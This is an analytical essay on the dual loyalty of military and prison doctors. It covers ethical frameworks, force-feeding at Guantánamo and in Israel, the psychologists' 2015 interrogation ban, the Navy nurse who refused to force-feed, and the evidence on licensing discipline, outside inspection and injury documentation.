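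The best argument for never putting the state first is trust. A soldier usually can't choose another doctor, and may have to tell this one things that could end the soldier's career. If the doctor might weigh the soldier's interests against the army's needs, the soldier has a reason to hide symptoms, and the army doesn't learn who is unfit. *Whose side are you on?*, an article about the non-combatant status of military medics, points out that the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions hold military doctors to the same ethical principles as every other doctor, and that soldiers should find this comforting. An absolute rule also spares the doctor from having to judge whether a colonel's reason is good enough while the colonel is in the room.

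The rule doesn't explain the exceptions for infectious disease and the like, and it is also hard to apply when a patient's health and wishes conflict. In a hunger strike, both supporters and opponents of force-feeding could say they were being loyal to the patient. The association forbids doctors to force-feed a prisoner who refuses food with a clear mind, even if he may die. Under the Department of Defense's 2006 policy, a commander could order feeding on medical advice to prevent death or serious harm. Jack Smith, a health official at the department, defended the policy at the workshop and questioned whether anyone in confinement is free enough to make a life-or-death decision.

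### Human rights as a limit

Physicians for Human Rights' working group called respect for the patient's human rights a "pre-condition" of ethical decision-making. A doctor therefore first rules out any option that would violate those rights, then weighs interests among the remaining options.

The group took this route because ordinary bioethics has no fixed ranking of duties. Its best-known framework requires doctors to respect patients' decisions, do good, avoid harm and be fair, but doesn't settle which duty comes first when they conflict. In 1997, a provincial health department told a teaching hospital in Cape Town to stop treating illegal immigrants and to report them. The hospital's ethics committee accepted that saving money was a legitimate aim but concluded that clinicians should not act as gatekeepers. The hospital therefore gave the job to its clerks, which kept the doctors out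 of it but did nothing for the immigrants. If the committee had started from human rights, it would have asked whether the policy was discriminatory, whoever enforced it.

Some rights cannot be weighed against the state's interests. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend certain rights in a declared emergency, as far as the situation strictly requires, but it may never suspend the ban on torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. On this view, the value of what al-Qahtani might have known was irrelevant to whether such treatment was permissible.

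The group proposed holding military doctors to civilian medical ethics, with exceptions "only for absolutely essential military purposes". A commission that included civilian health professionals would review each exception. Doctors could tell a commander whether a soldier was fit, what he should not do and for how long, but not the medical details, and the soldier should know what had been disclosed. Doctors should not treat the lightly wounded ahead of the badly wounded to get them back into battle.

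Many of a military doctor's conflicts involve no clear violation of human rights. Armies lawfully send healthy people into mortal danger, and it is hard to find a human right that protects a soldier with headaches but not the soldier beside him. The limit works well against abuse, but in these cases the answer depends on how someone interprets "absolutely essential". The group also admitted that volunteers may have waived some of their rights by enlisting, but doubted that conscripts could do so voluntarily.

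### Balancing by the principles of public health

Benatar and Upshur (2008), in *Dual Loyalty of Physicians in the Military and in Civilian Life*, looked for a test of when a doctor's obligation to a third party is legitimate. They thought that people greatly underestimate how far a doctor's loyalty can shift away from the patient. They took their test from public health ethics, which deals with when a government may restrict one person to protect others. Upshur had set out four principles for such restrictions in 2002:

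- **Harm.** The restriction must prevent harm to other people.
- **Least restrictive means.** Authorities should try education and voluntary measures before coercion.
- **Reciprocity.** Society must help people to comply and make up for the burdens it puts on them.
- **Transparency.** The people affected should have a part in the decision and be able to see how officials reached it.

Fitness to drive, one of the problems Benatar and Upshur discussed, shows how such a test can work. A patient with uncontrolled seizures who keeps driving could kill someone, so there is harm to prevent. The doctor first asks him to stop, reports him only if he refuses, and tells him about the report. If he lives where there are no buses, reciprocity would require some help with transport.

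Unlike a general appeal to national security, this gives a doctor reasons that others can check. But the doctor often cannot check the commander's side of the argument, because the number of lives that depend on a patrol, or on one man joining it, may be secret or unknown. Benatar and Upshur recognised that the military setting was harder and proposed independent ethics tribunals to settle conflicts of loyalty there. A tribunal could easily hear the case of a soldier who has been in treatment for six weeks, but it would be of little use to a surgeon with two casualties on the way.

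A deeper difficulty is that these principles suit cases where the patient is a danger to others, while armies often want to expose the patient to danger for other people's benefit. A principle that justifies keeping an infectious man at home doesn't obviously justify sending an injured one back to a road with bombs on it.

*Doctors with Borders* (Dunford 2023) reviews an attempt by the ethicist Nikki Coleman to adapt this approach to war. Her flowchart draws on the Siracusa Principles, which govern when a state may suspend individual rights, and on the idea of a supreme emergency. Her example was an experimental anthrax vaccine that coalition troops had to take in the Gulf War. An emergency might justify overriding their consent, but that alone would not suspend every other principle of bioethics. Doctors would presumably still have to watch for side effects and treat them.

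### A separate ethics for military doctors

In *Caring for Compatriots*, Gross agrees with the World Medical Association about peacetime, when soldiers are patients like any others, but argues that war changes this. An army at war treats its wounded partly so it can keep fighting, and writers who share his view think a doctor who joins the army accepts that purpose.

Eagan Chamberlin argues in *The Warrior in a White Coat* that a military doctor belongs to two professions and has sworn an oath to each. Medicine puts the individual first, while the military puts the mission first for the sake of a larger number of people. Judging the doctor only by medicine's standards ignores the military oath. In her example, when penicillin was scarce in North Africa during the Second World War, doctors gave it to men with venereal disease ahead of men with more serious infections, because those with venereal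 disease could return to duty sooner. The working group would call this unacceptable, but it would be acceptable under military morality as Eagan Chamberlin describes it.

The main argument for giving the mission weight is that other people's lives depend on it too. According to a passage quoted in *Dual Loyalty among Military Health Professionals* (2006), the country must win wars to protect itself, so it needs military physicians committed to "what is required to secure victory". Few writers conclude that the mission should always come first. *A Proposed Ethic for Military Medicine*, a chapter in a US Army textbook, describes doctors who sometimes give military necessity absolute priority and at other times give patients' interests some weight.

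The ethicist Edmund Howe turned this into a rule, which Dunford summarises. Doctors should defer to military need when it is absolute and otherwise use their own discretion, especially where the army gains little and the soldier could lose a lot. In Burma during the Second World War, doctors complied when commanders sent men with malaria and high fevers back into battle. Howe thinks the doctors were right, because they lacked the information and expertise to judge what the battle required. But a doctor hardly ever knows more about a battle than the commander does, so this reasoning could excuse compliance with almost any order the commander called necessary.

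Dunford goes much further and argues that doctors are fighters whose weapon is medicine. Her test case, which Howe reported as a true story, concerns the only surgeon at a small clinic in Iraq. An enemy soldier will die without an immediate operation, and an American with an equally urgent wound is on his way by helicopter. The senior officer, who is not a doctor, orders the surgeon to wait for the American, and Dunford thinks the surgeon should obey.

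The Geneva Conventions count against putting the state first, since they allow only medical urgency to decide the order of treatment. The laws of war also protect medical staff because they look after the wounded of either side. If doctors were fighters, the enemy would have less reason to spare them, and soldiers on both sides would be worse off.

### Advisers who treat nobody

Tornberg's claim that a doctor who helps interrogators is not functioning as a physician has some merit. Not everything a doctor does is medicine, and a doctor who sits in parliament doesn't owe anyone in that role the loyalty owed to a patient. Much of medical ethics exists to protect the trust that sick people place in whoever treats them. A detainee who knows that the psychiatrist observing him works for the interrogators has not placed any trust in that psychiatrist, so there is arguably none to betray.

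Bloche and Marks rejected this in 2005. They argued that healing is the core of a doctor's professional identity, and that it rules out certain acts whether or not the doctor has a patient. Doctors should not carry out even lawful executions, for instance, and in a lawful interrogation they should do no more than set limits that protect the detainee's health. But Bloche and Marks also wanted to help military doctors with the problem, and proposed "working with them to map a course between the two" commitments (quoted in Dunford).

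Medical organisations soon adopted a stricter rule that barred doctors from even monitoring an individual interrogation, whatever their role and however lawful the methods, according to *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment*. The Department of Defense declined to change its directives. The evidence better supports the stricter rule, because one reason lawyers gave for allowing interrogation sessions at the CIA's prisons was that a medical officer could stop them.

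The adviser argument would also exempt doctors from medical ethics when they assess people for courts or pension funds, since they have no patient in the usual sense there either. Yet the Physicians for Human Rights guidelines still require them to judge independently of whoever asked for the assessment. Commanders consult psychiatrists for their knowledge and for the authority their opinions carry. Both come from the profession, so it seems odd that commanders could have them while setting aside its ethics.

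### Davis's Ulysses contract

The philosopher Michael Davis developed that thought into a theory. He argues that an employer who hires a professional enters into something like a Ulysses contract, in which people bind themselves in advance because they expect to want the wrong thing later. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. Some psychiatric patients make such a contract, authorising treatment that they expect to refuse during a relapse.

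1. A profession consists of people in one occupation who organise voluntarily to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal. In serving it, they hold themselves to more than law, the market and ordinary morality demand.
2. These extra standards bind members because they are members, much as a promise binds only the person who made it. Someone who overhears a neighbour's diagnosis may be free to repeat it, but the neighbour's doctor is not.
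3. An army can choose whom to hire. For many tasks it could use an ordinary officer, another kind of healer or a scientist.
4. If it hires a physician, it gets someone whose standards are public and known beforehand. That is part of what makes a physician worth having. Wounded soldiers will talk to one, and a commander can rely on a fitness report because physicians are not supposed to write whatever they are told.
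5. The army can't have this benefit without the standards that produce it. By hiring a physician, it accepts that those standards override the obligations an employee would otherwise have.
6. An order to break the standards therefore asks for something the army has already given up. A doctor who refuses it does not fail in any duty to the employer.

The first step depends on a definition that Davis reached by what he calls a Socratic method. As the encyclopedia entry *Profession and Professionalism* explains, practitioners offer a definition, a philosopher replies with counter-examples, and they revise it until everyone is satisfied. A sociologist's definition might instead count an occupation as a profession because its members have high status or long training.

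Davis applied the theory to three supposed duties of military doctors: treating their own wounded before people in greater need, making chemical or biological weapons deadlier, and assisting at a rough interrogation. In each case, he concluded that the two loyalties only appear to compete, because the employment contract never covered the order. His theory also provides an answer to Tornberg that doesn't depend on the adviser having a patient. Under it, an army that wants advice free of medicine's limits should hire someone who is not a physician.

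The same argument applies outside medicine. A company hires an outside auditor because investors trust an auditor's signature, so it can't complain when the auditor refuses to sign false accounts. But the argument depends on the occupation having standards that an employer can know in advance, which is a problem for AI research.

One objection is that armies don't think they have made any such contract. Many teach their doctors that they are officers first. Howe holds that a doctor who enlists at least implicitly promises to support the mission, even against a patient's interests. Davis could reply that the army knew what a physician was when it recruited one. Still, if the two sides understood the contract differently, it is hard to argue that either silently agreed to the other's version. The working group wanted the terms, including those on triage, confidentiality and reporting abuses,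 put in writing before a doctor joined, which would remove most of the doubt.

It also matters whose standards count. In *Military Medicine*, her thesis as a US Army major, McKay (2013) treats military medicine as one profession rather than two. If she is right, the standards that the army accepts might already allow for the mission. A profession can also rewrite its standards to please the employer, as American psychologists did in 2005, in which case the employer gives up very little by agreeing to follow them.

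Schmitz, in *Just War and the Virtuous Physician* (2026), has a related worry about rules in general. In Nazi Germany the state changed the standards of care and offered doctors a grand outcome to justify the change, and many went along. Schmitz concludes that armies should train military doctors in virtues such as courage and honesty. His argument rests on a God-given natural law that many doctors don't believe in, and virtue alone doesn't settle how to weigh a headache against a patrol. But Lang's case supports his focus on character, since Lang knew what good care would have been.

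Finally, Davis's theory establishes who is in the right but provides no way to enforce it. A doctor facing an angry commander needs someone else to hold the army to its side of the contract, as the ropes and a crew with wax in their ears held Ulysses to his earlier orders.

### The soldier with the head injury

The speakers at the Institute of Medicine workshop drew on experience in their own fields and were fairly cautious. Elspeth Ritchie, an army psychiatrist, would let the eager soldier return at a suitable pace or on trial. For the reluctant soldier, she would talk to his commander about a temporary change of job or a trial of duty. Myron Harrison, a health adviser at ExxonMobil, said some company doctors would overrule an eager worker and restrict him, depending on how large and how imminent the risk was. He suggested a temporary non-combat role for the reluctant soldier. Kurt Spindler,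 a university team physician, would not send an eager player straight back if there was a clear risk of severe impairment. He would return a reluctant player who had no symptoms left, but the reluctant soldier still has some.

The ethical positions lead to roughly these answers:

| Position | Eager soldier | Reluctant soldier | Fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided loyalty | Unclear, since his health favours waiting and his own decision favours going | Recommend other duties | Whether the injury has affected his judgement of the risk |
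| Human rights as a limit | May return once he understands the risk | Report his condition truthfully and don't certify him fit if he isn't | Whether he is a volunteer or a conscript |
| Public health balancing | Hold him back if his symptoms endanger the patrol | Try other duties first, and go to a tribunal if the commander objects | How far his symptoms slow him down |
| Military medical ethics | Return him if he can do the job | Return him only if the need is absolute | How badly the unit needs him, and for what |
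| Adviser outside medical ethics | Give the commander an accurate forecast | Give the same forecast | Whether the doctor has also treated him |
| Ulysses contract | Apply the profession's standards of fitness | Apply the same standards, whatever the commander wants | What those standards require |

The sharpest disagreement, over the reluctant soldier, depends on what counts as absolute need. A shortage lasting several months is serious, but one man's absence will seldom decide a campaign, so Howe's rule favours keeping him back. But if every doctor reasons this way about every tired soldier, the unit may run out of people, which is close to what the commanders in Burma feared. The answer could therefore change with the number of similar cases, even if the state of this soldier's brain stays the same.

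For the eager soldier, some of the arguments are reversed. Concern for the mission can be a reason to keep him off patrol, since a man who sleeps badly and has daily headaches may react too slowly and get others killed. Letting him join it can be better for him as a patient. Ritchie warned that some soldiers who are kept back lose their military careers without disability compensation, and that isolation from their unit and the stigma of removal can harm them too. Harrison made a similar point about companies. Many doctors permanently remove workers with back injuries from their jobs, although there is little medical evidence that such injuries tend to recur, and the worker may care more about the wages than the risk.

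The size of the risk matters to almost all the positions, but the case describes it only as higher. If a second blast would probably leave the soldier disabled, his consent seems much less likely to be enough than if the blast would add a few weeks of headaches. The choice also becomes easier if the army has another useful job for him. According to Harrison, large employers can usually find one, but small ones often can't.

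Who makes the final decision also matters. In American college sport, the team physician decides whether a player is fit and the coach can't overrule that decision, so the university has bound itself much as Davis describes. In the army, the doctor recommends and the commander decides. The army's arrangement weakens the excuse for a false certificate, because the doctor can report the headaches truthfully and the commander can still order the man out. A commander who insists that the doctor certify the man as fit wants the doctor to share responsibility for the order.

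Harrison's test was that an act is probably unethical if it deceives anyone, whether the worker or the employer. He also noticed that doctors often doubt the symptoms reported by people who don't want to return to work, but almost never doubt the accounts of people who do. Soldiers have a motive to play down their headaches if they are eager to return and to exaggerate them if they are reluctant, so a doctor who questions only the reluctant ones is already favouring what the army wants.

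## Which safeguards for detainees worked?

A doctor who is right can still be overruled by a colonel, so reformers have tried to support doctors with written rules, independent employers, licensing bodies and inspectors. The evidence is strongest for prompt medical examinations and visits by outsiders. Declarations of medical ethics changed little at Guantánamo, and licensing bodies have punished almost no one.

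In its 2002 report for Physicians for Human Rights, the working group on dual loyalty admitted that efforts to strengthen ethical codes had "only marginally succeeded". It therefore proposed changes to the conditions in which doctors work. It said prison doctors should not report to prison administrators or be paid by the prison service, though another government department could pay them. Contracts should put the duty to report abuse above any promise of secrecy. Doctors should rotate out of closed institutions before they adopt the guards' point of view, and an independent ombudsman should advise them and take their reports. The group also wanted a monitoring body with a legal right to enter prisons and military sites and read the records, even if security concerns limited what it could publish.

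The group offered little evidence that these ideas worked, and the evidence was not much better 23 years later. Suh and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed papers in English, published up to February 2024, on dual loyalty among health professionals who work in custody. Two reviewers checked each paper separately, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 63 of the 639 papers, which included data, case studies and ethical argument. They coded each of the 63 for the competing loyalty, the setting, the kind of conflict and any suggested remedy.

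The conflicts fell into five groups: withholding or delaying care, treating people against their will (mostly by force-feeding), breaching confidentiality, taking part in cruel or needless procedures, and falsifying or omitting records. The remedies ranged from human-rights teaching in medical schools to military ethics tribunals. Only one remedy, discipline by licensing bodies, was up to regulators.

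The review did not measure whether any remedy reduced abuse, and a remedy that appears in many papers may just be popular with ethicists. Suh and colleagues called for the remedies to be evaluated. For now, the case for or against most safeguards rests on what happened when a state resisted them.

### Absolute prohibitions

Under a flat ban, doctors don't have to weigh anything. The *WMA Declaration of Tokyo* (1975) forbids doctors to take part in torture or degrading treatment, be present while anyone uses or threatens it, or supply premises, instruments, substances or knowledge for it. The current text also forbids them to use, or let others use, their medical skills or a detainee's health information to help interrogate that detainee, even lawfully.

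The Tokyo declaration was less than two years old when Lang examined Biko. The World Medical Association, which adopted it, has no direct power over doctors. It can exclude a national association, but it readmitted South Africa's in 1981, a year after the South African association supported clearing Lang and Tucker. In 2009, the World Medical Association acknowledged reports from around the world of health professionals inflicting ill-treatment, monitoring it and joining interrogations. A World Medical Association (2011) resolution recommended a system for auditing whether states respect the declaration, and the association was still recommending one in 2021.

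The declaration may still have had an effect, since doctors who cite it and quietly refuse leave little trace, while those who comply may turn up in an inquiry.

Hunger strikes provide a better test, because the ban on force-feeding competent prisoners is specific and outsiders often learn whether doctors obeyed it. Under the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), the doctor checks that the prisoner is mentally competent, takes a medical history and explains what fasting will do to the body. They then talk privately every day about whether the prisoner wants to continue and what should happen once he can no longer communicate. The ban also covers helping someone else force-feed the prisoner. A doctor who cannot accept this must say so at the start and refer the prisoner to one who can. The declaration also explicitly addresses dual loyalty, stating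 that a doctor who works for the prison owes the patient the same primary duty as any other doctor.

The World Medical Association tightened the text in 2006, largely because of Guantánamo, according to a letter published by the British health charity Medact. The association's *WMA condemns all forced feeding* explained that the final decision now had to lie with the physician.

At Guantánamo, a doctor assessed each hunger striker's weight, missed meals and signs of malnutrition, but the prison's commander, an admiral with no medical training, approved every order to force-feed. Navy medical staff strapped the men into restraint chairs, up to twice a day, and pumped a nutritional drink into their stomachs through a tube in the nose. These details come from the Miami Herald's *Navy nurse who refused to force-feed at Guantánamo keeps his job*. Courts did not enforce the Malta declaration either.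 Lawfare's *Navy Weighing Fate of Nurse who Refused To Perform Guantanamo Force-Feeding Procedures* reported that a US federal judge declined in November 2014 to suspend some of the procedures. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) notes that the European Court of Human Rights accepts force-feeding that saves a life, which conflicts with the declaration.

The same prohibition worked much better in Israel. In June 2014, the World Medical Association's leaders wrote to the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to oppose a bill that would allow force-feeding. *Israeli Premier urged to Reconsider Proposed Law Allowing Forced Feeding* (2014), published by the association, summarises the letter. Parliament passed the bill in July 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following year, but the Israeli Medical Association told its members not to comply. In August 2015, doctors at two civilian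 hospitals refused to force-feed Mohammed Allan, a Palestinian detainee who had fasted for about two months. No doctor seems to have used the law since.

Israeli doctors had civilian employers and a national association that openly opposed the law, while the Navy's doctors had neither. The result may not extend beyond hunger strikes, because human rights organisations have accused Israeli medical staff of complicity in the abuse of detainees from Gaza since October 2023. Hunger strikers may also die under the prohibition, as Khader Adnan, another Palestinian prisoner, did in an Israeli prison in May 2023 after nearly three months without food.

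### Role separation

Role separation is supposed to let a detainee talk to the doctor who treats him without helping his interrogators. At Guantánamo, the consultation team did not treat detainees but could still learn what they had told clinic staff. Separating the staff but not the records may be worse than no separation, because a detainee who knew that his doctor worked for the interrogators would have kept quiet.

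Separation also needs someone who can enforce it. The CIA's medical office objected to Mitchell and Jessen's double role but could not end it.

In forensic work, the doctor's duty is to the court, not to the person being examined. Training material from Physicians for Human Rights requires forensic doctors to explain this before they begin, say that the usual confidentiality does not apply, and obtain consent. Suh and colleagues recommend similar openness in ordinary hospitals and report that it has strengthened patients' trust. A warning is probably the best that a small prison with one doctor can offer, because that doctor may have to both treat and assess the same prisoner. No study seems to compare abuse in prisons that separate these roles with abuse in prisons that don't.

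### Moving prison health care to the health ministry

A prison doctor whose pay and promotion come from the health service has less to fear from the governor. Norway moved prison health care out of the prison service in 1988 and France in 1994. England completed the change in 2006, Scotland followed in 2011 and Finland in 2016. The World Health Organization and the UN's drugs and crime office recommended this transfer to all countries in 2013. Spain passed a law requiring it in 2003, but two decades later only the Basque Country, Catalonia and Navarre had made it.

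In England, the change brought prison clinics into the health service that everyone else uses and made their staff less isolated. But guards still control prisoners' access to care. The Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, found that prisoners missed about 40% of their hospital outpatient appointments in 2017–18, partly because prisons had too few officers to escort them. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee has repeatedly criticised French guards for staying in the room, or keeping prisoners in restraints, during hospital consultations.

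Katherine McLeod and colleagues (2020), in *Global Prison Health Care Governance and Health Equity*, described a "critical lack of evidence" on how different ways of running prison health care compare. The existing evidence is mostly about the quality of care, with little on whether doctors become less likely to cover up a beating. Many of the countries that made the change were also rich democracies whose prisons might have improved anyway.

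Biko's case suggests that giving doctors a separate employer, as reformers recommend, may not be enough. His doctors, Lang and Tucker, worked for the health department, not the police, but they still deferred to Goosen. Tucker met the police almost daily even though he didn't work for them. The working group's proposal to rotate doctors out of closed institutions addresses this regular contact more directly, though nobody seems to have tested it.

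Armies find it harder to give doctors a separate employer. The working group accepted this and suggested that military doctors at least report to other health professionals instead of the officers who run operations.

### Licensing discipline

Licensing bodies can end a doctor's career, but they have been slow to act against doctors who served the state, and most of the US complaints failed before anyone examined the facts. A credible threat of discipline ought to give a doctor a strong reason to refuse and a good excuse to offer the commander.

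South Africa's medical council decided in 1980 that Lang and Tucker had no case to answer. A small group of doctors, Frances Ames among them, took the council to court and won in 1985. The council held a proper hearing that July, almost eight years after Biko's death. It found Lang guilty of improper conduct and reprimanded him. It found Tucker guilty of disgraceful conduct and gave him a three-month suspension that he did not have to serve. After further protests, the council struck Tucker off in October 1985. He regained his licence in 1991, after an apology.

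The complainants had an unusual advantage because both doctors had already answered Kentridge's questions in public. The people who complained about American psychologists could rely only on leaked or declassified documents.

In 2010, the psychologist Steven Reisner asked New York's licensing authorities to investigate John Leso's work on the first consultation team. They declined because, they said, the conduct he described was not the practice of psychology. Tornberg had made a similar claim about doctors, but these authorities were responsible for policing the profession. A judge dismissed Reisner's lawsuit in 2011 because Leso had not harmed him personally. The American Psychological Association received a separate complaint about Leso in 2007 and closed it without charges at the end of 2013.

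Larry James, another army psychologist, worked with the consultation team at Guantánamo from 2003. Louisiana's licensing board dismissed a complaint against him because it was filed too late. Ohio's board told a second group of complainants in 2011 that it could not proceed to formal action. James has denied wrongdoing and says the army sent him to Guantánamo to stop abuse. No board tested his account or the complainants' at a hearing. Texas's board also dismissed a complaint against James Mitchell.

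No US licensing board seems to have disciplined anyone for taking part in these interrogations, but a civil lawsuit got further. Two former CIA prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, sued Mitchell and Jessen in 2015. The two psychologists settled for an undisclosed sum in August 2017, shortly before the trial. The plaintiffs had been harmed themselves or had lost a relative, so they had the standing that Reisner lacked, and by then they could draw on the Senate's summary.

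### The psychologists' ban of 2015

The possibility of losing a licence still influenced the Pentagon once the profession had a clear rule. On 7 August 2015, a month after Hoffman's report, the American Psychological Association's council voted 157 to 1, with six abstentions and one recusal, to keep psychologists out of national security interrogations, according to its *COR action regarding interrogations* (2015). KPBS's *Psychology Group Votes To Ban Members From Taking Part In Interrogations* (2015) reported that Larry James cast the only vote against.

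The American Psychological Association (APA) bars psychologists from conducting, supervising, attending or otherwise assisting national security interrogations, and from advising on conditions of confinement that could facilitate them, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *APA enacts historic resolution to remove psychologists from interrogations*. Just Security's *The APA's Watershed Move to Ban Psychologists' Complicity in Torture* reports that the APA's council also barred psychologists from working at Guantánamo and similar sites, unless they work directly for the detainees or for an independent human rights body, or treat military personnel. The interrogation ban does not cover domestic police interrogations.

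The association can expel members but can't withdraw their licences. But many state licensing boards include its ethics code in their own rules, so a military psychologist could not dismiss the ban as just a private organisation's opinion.

At first, the military kept its five psychologists at Guantánamo. They worked in the prison's mental-health unit and had some role in treating hunger strikers, according to a Guardian report archived by News Sniffer as *Guantánamo Bay psychologists to remain despite APA torture fallout*. By the end of the year, General John Kelly, who oversaw the base, had ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of activities with detainees because of the new rules, the Miami Herald reported. One motive was to keep them from losing their licences, according to Mic's *Guantanamo Psychologists Will No Longer Work in "Detainee Operations" for Ethical Reasons*.

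In January 2016, senior defence official Brad Carson asked the association to reconsider what he called its "blanket prohibition", as Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016) reported. The association did not lift the ban.

The ban therefore changed a security agency's practice within about five months, which none of the declarations had done. This doesn't show that a professional ban would have stopped the abuses of 2002. President Obama had limited interrogators to the army's published methods in 2009, so by 2015 the military could comply without giving up much. A government that badly wanted psychologists' help might have kept them on despite the ban, or hired people with no licence to lose.

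The ban also left detainees without treatment by psychologists. It allows independent psychologists to treat them, but the military does not let civilian psychologists into the prison, as The Intercept (2018) pointed out. In August 2018, military psychologists proposed letting their colleagues treat detainees again. According to the psychologist Chris Ferguson's account of the meeting, the association's board supported the change, which was apparently not meant to permit interrogation work. Opponents feared that a "health care role" under military command would bring back the old problem.

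BuzzFeed News' *In A Shocking Vote, Psychologists Reject Plan* reported that the council rejected the plan by 105 votes to 57, with 15 abstentions. The vote was much closer than in 2015, and the disagreement was reasonable. A detainee with severe depression might well prefer a military psychologist to none, but he could not be sure that what he said would stay confidential.

### The nurse who refused

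Professional rules matter most when someone in uniform acts on them alone. In the summer of 2014, a Navy nurse on a temporary posting to Guantánamo refused to continue force-feeding hunger strikers, and his commanders sent him home. He was a lieutenant with about 18 years' service, and the Navy has never released his name. Hundreds of doctors, nurses and medics had taken part in the feedings, and officials said he was the only one to refuse, according to Military Times' *Nurse who refused to force feed at Guantanamo back to duty* (2016).

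The Navy took nearly two years to resolve the case of a nurse who refused to force-feed detainees at Guantanamo. It first sought to punish him without a trial, and he asked for a court-martial instead. The Navy then dropped the criminal charges and began trying to discharge him, his lawyer, Ronald Meister, told Military Times in *Navy will not discharge Guantanamo nurse* (2015). His commander had recommended that he show a board why the Navy should keep him, according to JURIST's *No court martial for nurse who refused Guantanamo force-feeding* (2014).

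In April 2015, the head of Navy personnel decided that no board was necessary. But the draft charges went into his service record, where a promotion board could find them, and officials began to revoke his security clearance. He needed the clearance to do his full job, and he got it back only in 2016, the year he was due to retire. The clearance gave the Navy an easy second way to act against him, because it could threaten to revoke it without proving an offence in court.

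The American Nurses Association and Physicians for Human Rights had publicly supported the nurse. Senator Dianne Feinstein wrote to ask the defence secretary to end unnecessary force-feeding. The nurse also had a lawyer and a long, clean record. It's hard to say which of these saved his career, or whether a 23-year-old medic without them would have kept his career. The refusal did not end the feedings. In April 2015, a detainee told his lawyer he had counted 14 men whom staff were still force-feeding every day.

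While the case was open, the Defense Health Board, which advises the defence secretary, published recommendations that might have spared the nurse most of this. *Ethical Guidelines and Practices for U.S. Military Medical Professionals* (2015) recommended that commanders excuse health professionals from procedures that violate their professional code. Staff would still have to do hardship duty and care for troops on operations they objected to. The board also recommended that medical staff have independence similar to that of chaplains and military lawyers, and that deployed staff be able to contact an ethics adviser if the chain of command had not resolved their concern.

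The department adopted part of this. Under the Department of Defense's *Medical Ethics in the Military Health System* (2017), staff must know how to request recusal from a procedure they find ethically objectionable, and deployed staff can send questions to ethics consultants through an online portal. But the rules don't give staff a right to refuse. The armed forces accommodate a moral objection grounded in a professional code unless doing so could harm readiness, unit cohesion, or good order and discipline. A commander at Guantánamo could probably have argued that a nurse's refusal during a mass hunger strike caused such harm.

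The Navy's newest rules also leave much to the commander. The Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Medical Ethics* (2026) requires units at sea and with the Marines to send requests to its ethics committee through the operational chain of command. A doctor with a concern about the commander must therefore go through that commander or use the department-wide portal. The committee's advice is not binding, but the treating clinician makes the final decision about care.

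### Outside inspection

Inspectors can find out what doctors are too frightened to report, if they are allowed in. The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees to keep its findings confidential, and in return the detaining government gives it regular access to detainees and lets it interview them in private. The public learned of its criticism of medical practice at Guantánamo in 2004 only because someone leaked it.

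Even confidential visits can worry the people in charge. In October 2002, officials at Guantánamo discussed harsher interrogation methods, and the Senate Armed Services Committee later published the minutes. The base's lawyer said they might need to "curb the harsher operations" while the Red Cross was there. This is unusually direct evidence that inspections deter harsh treatment, though perhaps only while they last. The CIA did not let the Red Cross into its secret prisons. The Red Cross interviewed 14 of the CIA's prisoners only after the agency moved them to Guantánamo in September 2006, when the interrogations were over. It concluded that medical staff in the CIA's programme had grossly breached medical ethics.

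The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee has stronger powers. Its members can enter any place where a member state holds people, with little or no notice, and they can speak to detainees alone and see medical records. The committee publishes its reports only if the state agrees, which most do. If a state refuses to cooperate or improve, the committee can issue a public statement, as it did about Turkey in 1992. Its delegates had found a strapped bed at Ankara police headquarters that matched prisoners' descriptions of the one on which officers gave them electric shocks. Torture in Turkish police stations became less common over the next 15 years or so. But Turkey also wanted to join the European Union and rewrote its detention laws in those years, so the decline can't be credited to the committee alone.

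The United Nations set up a similar subcommittee under a 2002 treaty. Countries that join must also create national inspectorates, which can visit much more often. The United States has not joined. Australia has, but New South Wales refused to let the subcommittee into its prisons in October 2022. The subcommittee suspended its visit and cancelled the rest a few months later. Its right of access under the treaty did not get it into those prisons, though the refusal was at least public and embarrassing.

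The best comparative evidence comes from *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley. They and local researchers scored torture and more than 60 preventive measures in 16 countries over 30 years, and looked for associations between them. Safeguards in the first hours and days of detention, such as telling the family, letting the detainee see a lawyer and arranging an independent medical examination, had the strongest link with less torture, as long as police applied them in practice. Prosecuting torturers had the second strongest link and monitoring by visiting bodies the third, while complaints bodies had no measurable effect.

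The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which campaigns for inspections, commissioned the study, yet inspections came only third, which counts in the study's favour. Torture is secret, so scoring it involves a lot of judgement, and a government that starts letting in lawyers may already have decided to stop torturing detainees. Even so, this is much better evidence than exists for the other safeguards, and it fits the case of Biko, who saw no lawyer, relative or independent doctor before the injury that killed him.

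### Documenting injuries

An examination protects a detainee only if the doctor records the findings. The Istanbul Protocol, a United Nations manual that doctors and lawyers drew up in 1999 and revised in 2022, sets a standard method. The doctor sees the person without police in the room, asks what happened, examines the whole body, marks injuries on diagrams and assesses the person's mental state. The doctor then rates how well each finding fits the account, on a scale from "not consistent" to "diagnostic of" the alleged torture. If Lang had followed this method, he would have had to ask Biko about the bruise, and he could not have signed his certificate.

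Most of the figures on the effect of medical documentation come from asylum cases. Stuart Lustig and colleagues reported in 2008 that 89% of asylum seekers examined by Physicians for Human Rights volunteers won protection in the United States, compared with 37.5% of those without such an examination. Some of this gap must come from selection, since the people examined had lawyers who thought a medical report would help. The study also measured what happened to survivors after they had reached safety, so it can't show whether documentation deters torturers.

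The method may do little good where officials control the examination. In Mexico, doctors who worked for the prosecutor's office carried out many of the official examinations. Human rights organisations complained of long delays, and of examiners who treated the absence of marks as proof that there had been no torture. Iacopino and Stephen Xenakis, a psychiatrist and retired army general, reviewed the medical records of nine Guantánamo detainees in 2011. Military clinicians had recorded injuries and symptoms that fitted the men's allegations of torture, but had not investigated the causes. The records were still useful because outsiders could use them to draw the conclusion that the clinicians had avoided.

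### What each safeguard depended on

Each safeguard needed something that the rule itself could not supply.

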